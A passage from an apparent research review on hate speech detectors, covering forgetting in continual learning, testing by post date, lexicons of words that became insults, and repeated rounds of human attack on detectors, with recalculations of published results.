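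The AUC scores also do not show how poor some yes-or-no decisions became. On offensive tweets, the regularised hypernetwork's AUC fell only from 0.979 to 0.898, but its F1 fell from 0.815 to 0.143. An operator would have to set a new threshold for each definition after an update, which requires labelled examples of the old tasks.

### Does earlier training help with new tasks?

Omrani and colleagues emphasise that the regularised hypernetwork's few-shot AUC is nearly 5 points higher than that of the same network after sequential fine-tuning. For an operator, a more useful comparison is with an adapter trained from scratch on the same few examples, which scored 0.806, only 0.013 below the regularised hypernetwork. The plain adapter scored 0.765 after 26 stages of sequential fine-tuning. In this experiment, an operator who had updated a detector without protecting it against forgetting would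 have done better to discard it and train a new adapter.

The gain of 0.013 is also smaller than the variation between experiments. Even the jointly trained adapter, which task order shouldn't affect, had a few-shot AUC of 0.816 in the main experiment and 0.853 in the random-order one. Some downstream test sets contain fewer than ten positive texts, which makes individual scores unstable. The published significance tests don't include detectors trained afresh.

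The average also combines downstream tasks whose datasets were new to the detector with 34 whose datasets had also supplied upstream tasks. For those 34, mostly Dynabench texts with more specific labels, the detector had already trained on similar text. The individual task scores and the published averages imply the following split.

| Downstream tasks | Number | Adapter trained afresh | Regularised hypernetwork |
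|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset also used upstream | 34 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Dataset not used upstream | 24 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Earlier training helped with new labels on familiar kinds of text, but the fresh adapter did better on unfamiliar datasets. It scored higher on all seven tasks from CONAN, a collection of hate speech and replies to it, averaging 0.98 against 0.93. Those tasks mostly involve recognising which group a text is about, and a few examples may be enough for that. This comparison comes from single runs, so the small disadvantage of earlier training on unfamiliar datasets may not be real. Still, there is no sign that earlier training helped on these datasets, even though an operator facing a new kind of abuse would hope it did.

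Omrani and colleagues also varied the number of shots. All the detectors improved from 8 to 16 to 32 shots, and their ranking stayed the same, except that the regularised hypernetwork beat the unregularised one only with more shots.

#### Other task orders

Two more experiments changed the order of the upstream tasks. One kept the datasets in order of publication but reshuffled the labels within each, and the other put all 26 tasks in random order.

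| Order | Plain adapter, final | Plain adapter, few-shot | Regularised hypernetwork, final | Regularised hypernetwork, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 0.518 | 0.765 | 0.792 | 0.819 |
| Publication, labels reshuffled | 0.765 | 0.757 | 0.796 | 0.804 |
| Random | 0.678 | 0.832 | 0.786 | 0.809 |

Changing the order of the labels while keeping the datasets in the same order raised the plain adapter's final AUC by almost 0.25. The last dataset has only two labels, so the shuffle may have put "offensive" at the end. That label is closer to insults, obscenity and general toxicity than "hateful" is, so a detector that had just learned it would do better on the earlier tasks. Testing only one order can therefore make sequential fine-tuning look almost harmless or nearly useless.

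The regularised hypernetwork's final AUC changed by only 0.010 across the three orders, which is the best argument for using it. But in the random order, the plain adapter had the higher few-shot score, 0.832 against 0.809, and also beat an adapter trained afresh. Omrani and colleagues suggest that the last tasks in that order happened to suit the downstream ones. Unprotected updating can evidently help with new tasks as well as harm them, but an operator can't count on a favourable order.

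### Naming hate groups on Twitter

*Lifelong Learning of Hate Speech Classification on Social Media* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment that changed both the topic of hate speech and the set of possible answers. The tweets came from 42 hate groups, classified under 15 ideologies by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American organisation that monitors extremism. Each ideology was one stage, with up to three groups and 5,000 training tweets.

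In Qian and colleagues' experiment, the model had to name the group that posted each tweet. The data included no tweets from ordinary users, so the experiment provides little evidence about detecting toxicity. A model could do well by learning which topics each group writes about. Qian and colleagues ordered the stages by the date of the first tweet in each, but the data run from as early as 2009 to 2017 and the groups' tweets overlap in time, so the experiment doesn't test changing language either.

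For each tweet *x*, the model gives a score f(x, y) to every group *y* it has encountered so far and chooses the highest. Training adds up the following error over all the wrong groups:

max(0, 0.5 − f(x, correct group) + f(x, wrong group))

The error is zero once the correct group's score is at least 0.5 higher than the wrong group's. This design makes it possible to add new groups at any stage without changing the network.

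To limit forgetting, Qian and colleagues represent each tweet by a probability distribution instead of a fixed list of numbers, and train the model to reconstruct the tweet from it. After each stage, an algorithm clusters the representations and stores tweets from the densest clusters, because these are the most typical. The memory holds 1,000 tweets and their distributions, split equally among the stages so far. Later training penalises the model if its distributions for the stored tweets move away from the saved ones.

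The main measure is micro F1, which in a task like this equals the share of tweets labeled correctly. The table gives its average over the stages completed so far.

| Method | After 5 stages | After 10 stages | After 15 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 16.4% | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| Sequential fine-tuning with BERT | 16.4% | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| EWC | 20.4% | 6.8% | 7.3% |
| GEM | 31.0% | 12.5% | 15.1% |
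| Replay of random tweets | 44.4% | 15.8% | 15.2% |
| Qian and colleagues' method | 49.8% | 47.3% | 44.6% |
| Joint training | 67.1% | 37.2% | 38.6% |

After five stages, sequential fine-tuning scored zero on the first four, and using BERT made no difference. As in the study by Senarath and Purohit, new stages brought new labels, and the model stopped choosing the old ones. Random replay worked well while the memory held a few hundred tweets per stage, but its scores fell as each stage's share shrank to fewer than 70.

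Qian and colleagues' method finished with a higher score than joint training. They explain that a model trained in sequence does very well on the stage it has just finished, which raises its average, while a jointly trained model has to handle all the groups at once. The probability distributions contributed most to the result. The final score was 11.3% without them and 30.9% when the method stored random tweets instead of typical ones.

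The method's score on the first stage, the oldest material, soon dropped almost to zero, which the average doesn't show. The same thing happened when the researchers changed the order. They think the model sees too few tweets in the first stage to learn to reconstruct them, and suggest training the reconstruction part on a large collection of tweets beforehand.

Macro F1 was 5.1% for the method and 3.6% for joint training. Qian and colleagues attribute these low figures to imbalanced data, but imbalance can't fully explain them. With at most three groups per stage, macro F1 over those groups would be at least a third of micro F1, or about 15% for their method. The calculation probably also included groups with no tweets in the test set, each scoring zero, so the micro F1 figures are easier to interpret.

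### Getting more from a small memory

Senarath and Purohit's later experiments suggest another way to make a small memory more useful, which is to replay altered copies of the stored examples. On Civil Comments, final accuracy was 64.2% with random replay and 76.2% with their method, which uses altered copies both to choose which examples to store and to replay them. Accuracy fell to 75.5% without the copies in the choosing step and to 63.3% without them in replay, so the improvement came mostly from giving the detector more varied versions of old examples rather than from choosing the examples more carefully.

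Senarath and Purohit's word replacements could change a label, because a word may have both an abusive and a harmless sense. To prevent this, they trained a small model to judge whether a dictionary definition relates to hate speech, and used only matching senses. The model was 80% accurate, but final accuracy on Civil Comments was only 0.3 points higher with these replacements than with random ones. For disguised text, an operator could make the copies by applying old perturbation types to stored comments, which would normally leave their labels unchanged.

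## What does testing by date show that undated benchmarks miss?

A test by date uses the date each post was written, so it can show how a detector handles text newer than its training data. Omrani and colleagues instead ordered their datasets by publication date, and Kang and colleagues chose the order of the disguises in DynEscape themselves. The published results of tests by date are weaker evidence that detectors get worse over time than they appear, mostly because the share of hateful posts changed along with the date.

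### Random and chronological splits

Most hate speech datasets cover several months or years. In a random split, the researcher shuffles the posts and uses, for example, 80% for training and 20% for testing. In a chronological split, the researcher trains on posts from before a certain date and tests on later ones.

A random split lets the detector learn from the future. Suppose a dataset covers one year, and users start writing a new insult in October. Three posts contain it, and one of them ends up in the test set. The chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. In general it is

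1 − (1 − s)^k

where *s* is the share of posts used for training and *k* is the number of other posts with the word. If the researcher instead trains only on posts from before October, the chance is zero, which is the situation an operator would actually have been in. The same leak affects the names of politicians, places and news events, which a detector can learn to associate with hateful posts.

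The effect can be large, as it was for the malware classifiers that Pendlebury and colleagues tested.

A low score on later posts doesn't prove that the detector is out of date, because those posts may be harder to classify. To check, a researcher can train a second detector on recent posts and run both on the same test set. A split by date also controls only the labelled examples used to train the detector. A language model may already know a new word from the web text it was trained on, so the researcher has to compare the dates of the test posts with the model's training cutoff.

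### Italian tweets month by month

*Time of Your Hate* (Florio, Basile and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test of this kind. The researchers worked on Contro l'odio, a website that has tracked hate speech against immigrants on Italian Twitter since 2018. Its classifier was trained on tweets from 2017, and they wanted to know how well such a classifier would work on later tweets.

Paid annotators labelled about 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. Florio and colleagues tested AlBERTo, a version of BERT trained on Italian tweets, and a support vector machine, an older, simpler classifier. They first trained both on 11,009 tweets from 2015 to 2017 and did not update the models. Each score is an average of five runs.

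AlBERTo's F1 on hateful tweets fell from 0.557 in September to 0.330 in February, and the simpler classifier's fell from 0.540 to 0.256. But the share of tweets labelled hateful also fell, from 32.5% to 8.6%. That drop in hateful tweets alone lowers precision, and therefore F1, even if the detector works as before.

Florio and colleagues mention the lower share of hateful tweets as a likely factor but don't calculate its effect, though their published figures make this possible. In September, AlBERTo caught 54% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 17% of the others. The table shows what its F1 would have been if those two rates had stayed the same. It also gives balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the share of hateful tweets.

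| Month | Hateful tweets | F1, reported | F1 if only the share had changed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | 32.5% | 0.557 | 0.566 | 68% |
| October | 17.1% | 0.503 | 0.452 | 74% |
| November | 15.8% | 0.448 | 0.437 | 71% |
| December | 15.9% | 0.445 | 0.438 | 72% |
| January 2019 | 9.8% | 0.360 | 0.343 | 72% |
| February | 8.6% | 0.330 | 0.318 | 73% |

The two September figures differ slightly because the published scores are averages over several runs. After September, the reported F1 is always a little higher than the calculated one, so the change in share explains the whole decline. Balanced accuracy was higher in every later month than in September. AlBERTo shows no sign of getting worse during these six months, though it may have lost accuracy before the test began, since its newest training tweets were already more than eight months old.

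Florio and colleagues suspect that the labels also became less consistent, because the examples in the annotators' guidelines came from earlier years. If the annotators overlooked newer forms of hate, some of AlBERTo's apparent false alarms were correct.

#### Does newer training data help?

Florio and colleagues also retrained AlBERTo on recent tweets. This comparison is more convincing because every version is tested on the same set in a given month. The scores are macro F1.

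| Test month | 2015–2017 tweets only | Previous month only | All months since September | All months since September, plus 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 0.674 | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.694 |
| November | 0.642 | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.684 |
| December | 0.628 | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.680 |
| January | 0.610 | 0.661 | 0.687 | 0.666 |
| February | 0.587 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.667 |

For the February test, 2,000 tweets from January were more useful than 11,009 older ones. Adding the older tweets to the recent ones made AlBERTo worse in four of the five months.

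Age may not be the only reason. The software that collected the older tweets cut them off at 140 characters, so they averaged 24 words, compared with 38 in the newer set. The recent training tweets also came from the same labelling project as the test tweets. A detector trained on them could do better because it had learned from tweets closer in length to the test tweets, or from the same annotators' habits, even if the language of hate speech hadn't changed.

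Florio and colleagues estimate that training data should be no more than six months older than the text a detector will classify. However, they had no training tweets from the first eight months of 2018, so their experiment can't show where the limit is.

#### Events and keywords

*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) found that time had a larger effect on datasets that covered a longer period and on those that researchers collected by keyword search, especially with keywords about a specific event. This makes sense because a classifier trained on posts about one event can learn the names and places involved, which are little help once people are discussing something else.

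In one dataset, the researchers removed words about the topic from abusive texts. They conclude that training on more varied data, adapting the model to the new material or using a large language model can reduce the problem. But they studied only changes of topic, and they had few datasets. Of the dated datasets, only two were in English and only two covered more than three years. Their results therefore don't show how quickly detectors fall behind new disguises.

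### Twenty models on six years of Reddit posts

In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) examine whether a model that does well on an undated benchmark also copes with changing language. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and several sizes of the open models FLAN-T5 and mT0. They gave the models no examples and asked them to classify each text as "respectful" or "toxic".

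Their first experiment uses 3,000 Reddit comments from 2017 to 2022. For each year, they calculated F1 separately for hateful and non-hateful comments. The overall score is

time-sensitive macro F1 = (1 / T) × Σ F1(t), for t = 1 to T

where F1(t) is the macro F1 in year *t* and T is the number of years. GPT-4o had the highest score, 0.708, followed by the largest FLAN-T5 model with 0.683.

From the 2017 comments to the 2022 comments, most models' F1 scores fell on hateful comments and rose on non-hateful ones. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful comments fell from 0.762 to 0.603. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely on old associations between words and miss new ones. Their example is "gammon", which means a kind of ham but became a political insult in Britain.

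GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, after all of these comments were written, so the model probably had the chance to learn the new meanings. There is also a simpler explanation, as with the Italian tweets.

#### How much of the fall comes from the share of hateful comments?

Di Bonaventura and colleagues don't publish the share of hateful comments in each year, but one model's scores reveal it. The smallest FLAN-T5 model never labelled anything hateful. If *p* is the share of non-hateful comments, its precision on that class is *p* and its recall is 1, so

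F1 = 2p / (1 + p), and therefore p = F1 / (2 − F1)

One detector labeled every comment non-hateful, yet its F1 score for non-hateful comments rose from 0.671 in 2017 to 0.828 in 2022. For that to happen, the share of non-hateful comments must have risen from about 50% to 71%.

GPT-4o's two F1 scores for 2017 are consistent with a set of 120 comments in which it caught 48 of about 60 hateful comments and wrongly flagged 18 of about 60 harmless ones. The last column below keeps those rates, 80% and 30%, fixed for all six years.

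| Year | Hateful share, test comments (calculated) | Hateful share, full dataset | GPT-4o's F1, reported | F1 if only the share had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% | 52% | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 2018 | 38% | 47% | 0.713 | 0.701 |
| 2019 | 33% | 41% | 0.674 | 0.665 |
| 2020 | 32% | 42% | 0.640 | 0.654 |
| 2021 | 30% | 40% | 0.631 | 0.644 |
| 2022 | 29% | 39% | 0.603 | 0.635 |

The change in share accounts for about 0.13 of the 0.16 that GPT-4o lost.

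The third column is an independent check from *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data*, by Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), who created the dataset. Their yearly counts cover all 15,000 labelled comments, including the 3,000 in the test set, and the hateful share falls there too. The share is higher in the full dataset because the researchers found most of the comments by searching for insults or using a classifier, whereas a third of the test comments are a random sample. Weighting the calculated shares by the number of comments per year gives an average of 32%, close to the test set's actual 31.5% (945 of 3,000).

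The same method gives approximate error rates for other models. If *e* is the share of comments a model got wrong, and F(h) and F(n) are its F1 scores on hateful and non-hateful comments, then

hateful comments caught = e × F(h) / (2 × (1 − F(h)))

non-hateful comments left alone = e × F(n) / (2 × (1 − F(n)))

as shares of all comments. These two shares and *e* add up to 1, which gives the value of *e*.

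| Model | F1 on hateful comments, 2017 → 2022 | Hateful comments caught | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.762 → 0.603 | 80% → 81% | 30% → 36% |
| FLAN-T5, largest | 0.748 → 0.557 | 73% → 66% | 22% → 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.685 → 0.525 | 86% → 93% | 66% → 67% |
| mT0, second largest | 0.505 → 0.381 | 48% → 49% | 43% → 44% |
| Perspective | 0.494 → 0.443 | 35% → 34% | 7% → 8% |

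Di Bonaventura and colleagues use this mT0 model as their example of long-term decline, but its error rates hardly changed. GPT-3.5 caught more hateful comments in 2022 than in 2017, yet its F1 fell by 0.16. The largest FLAN-T5 model got somewhat worse on both measures. But there were only about 60 comments of each kind in 2017, so a difference of seven or eight points could easily be due to chance.

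The yearly scores therefore give little evidence that hate speech became harder for these models to detect. Publishing each year's recall, false alarm rate and number of comments would have made this clear.

A detector's score can be steady over time and still be low. Di Bonaventura and colleagues describe TimeLMs, a group of models regularly updated with new tweets, as more robust over the years than the other models. But TimeLMs averaged a macro F1 of only 0.372, below the 0.483 that Haber and colleagues calculated for random guessing on the same test set.

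#### Translated comments

The comments are also poorly suited to studying changes in English. Haber and colleagues collected them from forums related to Singapore and removed those in English. About 81% of the full dataset is Indonesian and 11% is Malay. Di Bonaventura and colleagues used an "English version" of the dataset, which is very probably the one Haber and colleagues made with Google Translate.

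Machine translation can replace slang with standard words and correct or garble misspellings, so many disguises may have disappeared before the models received the text. Haber and colleagues trained an English model on the translations, and it caught only 50% of the attacks, compared with 68% for the best models for the original text. Differences between the models may explain some of this gap, but translation probably contributed. British political insults such as "gammon" are also unlikely to occur in translated Indonesian.

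The labels don't quite match the research question. Haber and colleagues labelled online attacks, which they define as aggression towards any identifiable target. About 71% of the attacks were on individuals and only 9% were on social groups, so many would not count as hate speech under HateCheck's definition. The three annotators for each comment all agreed only about half the time. Many of the models' apparent errors are therefore on comments that the annotators disagreed about.

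### New words in otherwise identical sentences

In the second experiment of *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura and colleagues avoid the problem of changing shares by comparing 341 pairs of sentences from NeoBench, a dataset of words that came into use between 2020 and 2023. One sentence in each pair uses an established word, and the other uses a new word with the same meaning and part of speech. Three of the researchers labelled the sentences as hateful or not, with substantial agreement (kappa = 0.67).

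They measured the flip rate, here the share of pairs in which the new word changed the model's label. They also counted how often a model answered correctly for the original sentence but gave an unusable answer for the one with the new word. They call this hallucination, although the term more often means making up facts.

| Model | Label flip rate | Unusable answers caused by the new word | Macro F1 |
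|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 2.9% | Not applicable | 0.707 |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 0.0% | 0.664 |
| FLAN-T5, largest | 14.0% | 0.9% | 0.600 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.9% | 0.9% | 0.489 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.0% | Not applicable | 0.484 |

Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of pairs. Perspective changed its label in only about ten pairs and had the highest macro F1. OpenAI's moderation service gave every sentence the same label, so its label never changed.

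That service's macro F1 also shows that few of the sentences are hateful. Its F1 on hateful sentences must be zero, so its F1 on the others is twice 0.484, or 0.968. The formula used for the Reddit comments then implies that about 94% of the sentences are non-hateful, which leaves only around 20 hateful pairs. The experiment therefore mostly measures whether new words change a model's classification of non-hateful sentences. It can't reliably show whether those words help hateful sentences get past a detector.

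The researchers also don't report how often the models change their labels when one established word replaces another. Language models can be sensitive to any change of wording, so some of the label changes may be unrelated to the word's age. A control group of pairs with ordinary synonyms would test this. If GPT-4o changed its label in 9% of those pairs too, the newness of the words would not be the cause.

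On average, models flipped 6.5% of labels for words formed from existing ones, such as "doomscrolling", and 6.4% for entirely new terms, such as "long covid". They flipped 5.3% for old words with a new meaning, but the published percentages imply only 47 pairs in this group, so the lower rate is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Do undated benchmarks rank the models differently?

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also ran the 20 models on four undated benchmarks: HateCheck, HateXplain, the Implicit Hate Corpus and Dynabench, which consists of examples that people wrote to fool a detector. They then compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

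ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d² / (n × (n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

Seven of the eight published correlations between undated and dated tests are negative, but all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero. For HateCheck and the Reddit comments, the correlation is −0.27, with an interval from −0.59 to 0.13. The correlations are therefore compatible with no relationship, and in some cases with a moderately positive one. The researchers nevertheless conclude that undated benchmarks are unreliable guides to performance as language changes.

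More seriously, the published correlations don't match the scores the researchers say they used to calculate them. The table compares the published correlations with those calculated from the macro F1 scores in the same paper.

| Undated benchmark | Reddit comments, published | Reddit comments, recalculated | New words, published | New words, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 | 0.70 | −0.07 | 0.66 |
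| Dynabench | −0.15 | 0.70 | −0.31 | 0.65 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.68 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

For HateCheck and the Reddit comments, the squared differences in rank add up to 396, so the correlation is 1 − 2,376 / 7,980 = 0.70. GPT-4o, Perspective and the larger FLAN models do well on both tests, and the smallest models do badly on both. All the recalculated correlations have 90% intervals entirely above zero.

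A calculation error seems the most likely reason that the published correlations don't match the published scores. The choice of measure for the dated tests can't explain the mismatch, because the correlations between the undated benchmarks don't match either. The published correlation between HateCheck and Dynabench is 0.39, but their scores give 0.93. Judging by the published scores, a model that does well on an undated benchmark usually does well on the dated tests too.

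The undated benchmarks still agree more with each other, with an average recalculated correlation of 0.89. They are also less useful for choosing among good models. Among the ten models with the best scores on the Reddit comments, the correlation with HateCheck is −0.13. Two detectors trained on successive rounds of human attacks came first and second on HateCheck but ninth and tenth on Reddit. The dates of the comments could explain this, but so could the translation or the different definition of hate.

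Some of the rankings are based on very few answers. Di Bonaventura and colleagues excluded answers that did not follow the instructions, and DeepSeek's model followed them for only 0.5% of HateCheck, or about 20 sentences. The newest model they tested with a known training date is GPT-4o, so the results are weak evidence about the language models available in 2026.

### Words that become insults without changing their spelling

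A test of altered spellings can't show whether a detector recognises an ordinary word that has become an insult. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) provides a lexicon of 19 such English terms, including "snowflake" and "shill", with 73 neutral and 44 derogatory meanings. Most of the words still have their harmless meaning, so a detector can't simply flag every use.

Franzese and colleagues started with 21,263 entries from nine lists of offensive words. They kept the 2,503 words that had both neutral and derogatory definitions in Wiktionary and occurred at least four times in each of two collections of text. One consists of American newspapers from 1770 to 1964, and the other has about 50 million online posts from 2001 to 2024, mostly from extremist forums.

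A small language model was then given each word's definitions without the word itself, to keep the model from relying on its existing associations with the word. The model selected 522 words with both an offensive and a harmless meaning.

Next, two versions of Gemini 3 classified these words twice, once in the role of a linguist from the early 20th century and once in that of a modern one. A word became a candidate if it was classified as offensive in only one role. The results varied so much that any two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their candidates. Franzese and colleagues therefore ran each model ten times, combined its results, and kept the 23 words that both models had found. They removed four of these after reading the definitions and sample sentences.

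With so little agreement between runs, the lexicon probably leaves out many suitable words. The researchers point out that the process recovered all five words they had chosen beforehand as a check. But they picked those five because they were clear examples, so recovering them doesn't show how well the process finds less obvious ones.

#### What the lexicon could add to a test

Franzese and colleagues suggest using the lexicon to check for both kinds of error. A detector should not flag "snowflake" in a weather report, but it should flag the word when somebody uses it as an insult. Because the spelling is the same in both cases, the detector has to use the context.

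The lexicon isn't a ready-made test, because it contains definitions rather than labelled sentences. Researchers would have to collect dated sentences for each word and label each one with the meaning the writer intended. They could then plot, for each year, a detector's recall on the derogatory meaning and its false alarms on the harmless one.

The word counts published with the lexicon can't replace this work. "Snowflake" occurs 10,836 times in the old newspapers and 1,923 times in the modern posts, but these figures combine all its meanings. The two collections also leave a gap from 1965 to 2000, so they can't show when a word became an insult during those decades.

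All 19 words moved from neutral to derogatory. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their newspaper sources, which rarely printed slurs. A test based on the lexicon would therefore miss the opposite change, in which a group reclaims a slur and uses it neutrally or positively. An outdated detector would wrongly flag members of the group who use the word this way.

The researchers argue that hate speech detectors get worse over time, citing a fall in scores that Florio and colleagues found. Most of that fall came from the lower share of hateful tweets. The lexicon would be useful even if detectors declined slowly, but the researchers need better evidence of how urgent the problem is.

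### Is there a dated collection of real disguises?

No public dataset appears to include real disguises, the dates people wrote them, and labels for both toxicity and disguise. The spellings in ANTHRO are real but have no published dates, and the disguises in DynEscape are artificial.

The closest resource is a set of 76,378 tweets from 100 dates in 2021 and 2022, which Ali and colleagues drew at random from Twitter's public stream. They used the tweets to look for new insults and ways of hiding abuse. Their method represents each word as a list of numbers based on how people use it, then finds words used similarly to known insults. The researchers checked the results by hand and rejected 36% of the suggested words as harmless or irrelevant.

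Ali and colleagues don't describe labelling the tweets by type of disguise, and the sample is probably too small for a yearly test anyway. At the rates assumed earlier for HateDay, the sample would contain about 76 disguised toxic tweets, fewer than one per date.

Larger dated collections exist. Haber and colleagues published more than three million unlabelled comments with their posting times, and the forum posts behind *HALTT* cover more than two decades. A researcher could search these collections for altered spellings with a method like ANTHRO's and record when each spelling first appeared and how long people kept using it. Like ANTHRO, such a record would miss disguises that filters had already blocked.

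## Do repeated rounds of human attack produce detectors that last?

Even without a dated record of real disguises, researchers can test a detector by paying people to adapt their attacks to it. They then retrain the detector on those attacks and repeat the process. Detectors trained this way get much better at resisting the kinds of attack they were already trained on. The evidence that they also resist new kinds is much weaker, and one detector that had been through four rounds failed badly when its attackers had to use emoji.

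Researchers call the method dynamic adversarial data collection. Each round has four steps:

1. People write texts and enter them into the current detector, which shows them its label straight away. They try to make it miss a hateful text or flag a harmless one.
2. Other people check the labels, and experts settle disagreements.
3. The researchers retrain the detector on the new texts, usually together with all the older data.
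4. In the next round, people attack the retrained detector.

In DynEscape, a program applies the same nine perturbation types whatever the detector has learned. Human attackers notice when repeated letters stop working and try something else, as users of a real platform would. But they can change spelling, wording and topic at once, which makes it harder to tell what caused an error.

*Dynabench* (2021) introduced an open-source website for running such rounds. Both main studies on hate speech used it, and the first produced the Dynabench hate data that Omrani and colleagues included in their benchmark.

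### Four rounds against a hate speech detector

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) started with a RoBERTa detector trained on 468,928 texts from 11 public datasets. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators wrote 41,255 texts to attack it and its successors.

| Round | What the annotators did | Texts | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
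| 1 | Used their own ideas | 11,157 | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | Worked from a list of known weaknesses | 9,996 | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | Adapted hateful posts they found online | 9,950 | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | Did the same, each focusing on one targeted group | 10,152 | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The paper's text swaps the last two columns, but its separate error rates for each type of hate fit the version shown here.

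The overall error rate fell from 54.7% in round 1 to 27.7% in round 4. Vidgen and colleagues think this understates the improvement, because the annotators became more skilled. But the task also changed. From round 2, half the texts were edited copies with the opposite label, such as a hateful sentence rewritten to attack the local council instead of a group of people. Pairing each text with its edited copy discourages a detector from relying on single words. The annotators wrote these copies without seeing the detector's answers, so the copies may have been less effective as attacks.

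#### Gains and forgetting

Vidgen and colleagues set aside a tenth of each round's texts for testing. About half of these came from annotators whose writing was not in the training data. The researchers began separating annotators this way after finding that scores dropped substantially on texts by unfamiliar annotators, which suggests that a detector can learn its attackers' habits.

The table gives macro F1, averaged over five training runs. The first four detectors also trained on the older public data, and the last four trained only on a single round.

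| Attacks in the training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Rounds 1–2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Rounds 1–3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Round 1 only | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Round 2 only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |
| Round 3 only | 72.7 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 73.2 |
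| Round 4 only | 72.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 69.6 |

Training on round 1 raised the score on the round 1 test from 44.8 to 90.2, and training on round 2 raised the score on the round 2 test from 66.1 to 77.1. Adding round 3 made no clear difference, even on the round 3 test, where the score went from 77.0 to 75.9.

Vidgen and colleagues take the lower scores on later rounds as a sign that the attacks got harder. That may be true, but the detector trained on no attacks scored higher on rounds 3 and 4 than on round 1, whose annotators had targeted its particular weaknesses. Training on round 1 also did little to prepare it for the later texts, which drew on real posts. Its score on the round 3 test fell slightly after that training.

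Most of the improvement on later rounds came from round 2. A detector trained only on that round's roughly 8,000 training texts came within about one point of the full detector on round 4. It also did better on rounds 3 and 4 than detectors trained only on those rounds. Round 2 was the first with edited copies and the only one with a list of weaknesses, so the instructions to annotators may have mattered more than the number of rounds.

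The detectors did not forget earlier rounds, as expected, because each retraining included all the earlier data. Backward transfer, the change in a round's test score since the detector was first trained on that round, was +1.8 points for round 1 and +0.9 for round 2. The detector trained only on round 4 scored 20 points lower on the round 1 test than the one trained only on round 1. That gap shows why an operator should keep old attacks, but it doesn't measure forgetting, because the round 4 detector was never trained on round 1. Fine-tuning one detector on each of the four rounds in turn would measure forgetting.

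#### Disguises among the attacks

Only some of the attacks were disguises. The list for round 2 had ten ways of writing hateful text and twelve kinds of harmless text likely to cause false alarms. Three of the ten altered spelling: swapped characters, stretched words and spaces between letters. The published scores don't separate these three from the rest. But over the last three rounds, subtle hostility fooled the detectors 46% of the time, compared with 18% for threats. Much of the remaining difficulty therefore had little to do with spelling.

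HateCheck has separate spelling tests, but Vidgen and colleagues report only broader results. Accuracy on the whole suite rose from 60% before the attacks to 95% after three rounds of training, with similar results on hateful and harmless sentences. However, the round 2 list covers many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests. The researchers also found 21 sentences that matched HateCheck's apart from capitals and punctuation. So few matches can't explain the 35-point gain, but the overlap in weaknesses could explain a good part of it.

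### Three more rounds, this time with emoji

*Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) took a detector trained on all four earlier rounds and had ten annotators attack it with texts containing at least one emoji. The annotators fooled it more than 60% of the time, 35 percentage points more than in the last round without emoji. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the new detector had a different architecture, DeBERTa, and the annotators had different instructions. Still, four rounds of attack had clearly not prepared the detector for a kind of text that was rare in its training data.

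Kirk and colleagues ran three weekly rounds, which produced the 5,912 texts of HatemojiBuild. Half of these texts are edited copies with the opposite label. They also wrote HatemojiCheck, a set of 3,930 short test sentences modelled on HateCheck. It has 2,126 hateful sentences with emoji and 1,804 edited versions, in which they changed the target, reversed the sentiment or removed the emoji.

The hateful sentences cover seven uses of emoji. The table compares Perspective's identity attack score, at a threshold of 0.5, with the detector after all three emoji rounds.

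| Use of emoji | Cases | Perspective | After three emoji rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a threatening verb | 300 | 94% | 84% |
| Replaces the name of a group | 120 | 14% | 83% |
| Replaces an insulting description | 260 | 92% | 100% |
| Replaces the group and the verb or description | 288 | 0% | 77% |
| Negative emoji after a neutral sentence | 288 | 73% | 87% |
| Positive emoji after a hateful sentence | 440 | 93% | 89% |
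| Replaces letters in a word | 430 | 59% | 91% |

Perspective did worst when an emoji stood for the targeted group, because nothing else in the sentence identified the group. Its good results on other uses came partly from ignoring the emoji. It flagged 94% of the sentences with a threatening emoji, but it still flagged 80% when a friendly emoji replaced the threatening one.

The retrained detectors have a similar problem with neutral sentences such as "My new manager is a woman". After one emoji round, the detector caught 99% of these sentences when a negative emoji followed, but it also flagged 55% of them when there was no emoji, so it probably caught some of them for reasons other than the emoji.

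Most of the benefit came from the first round of about 2,000 texts.

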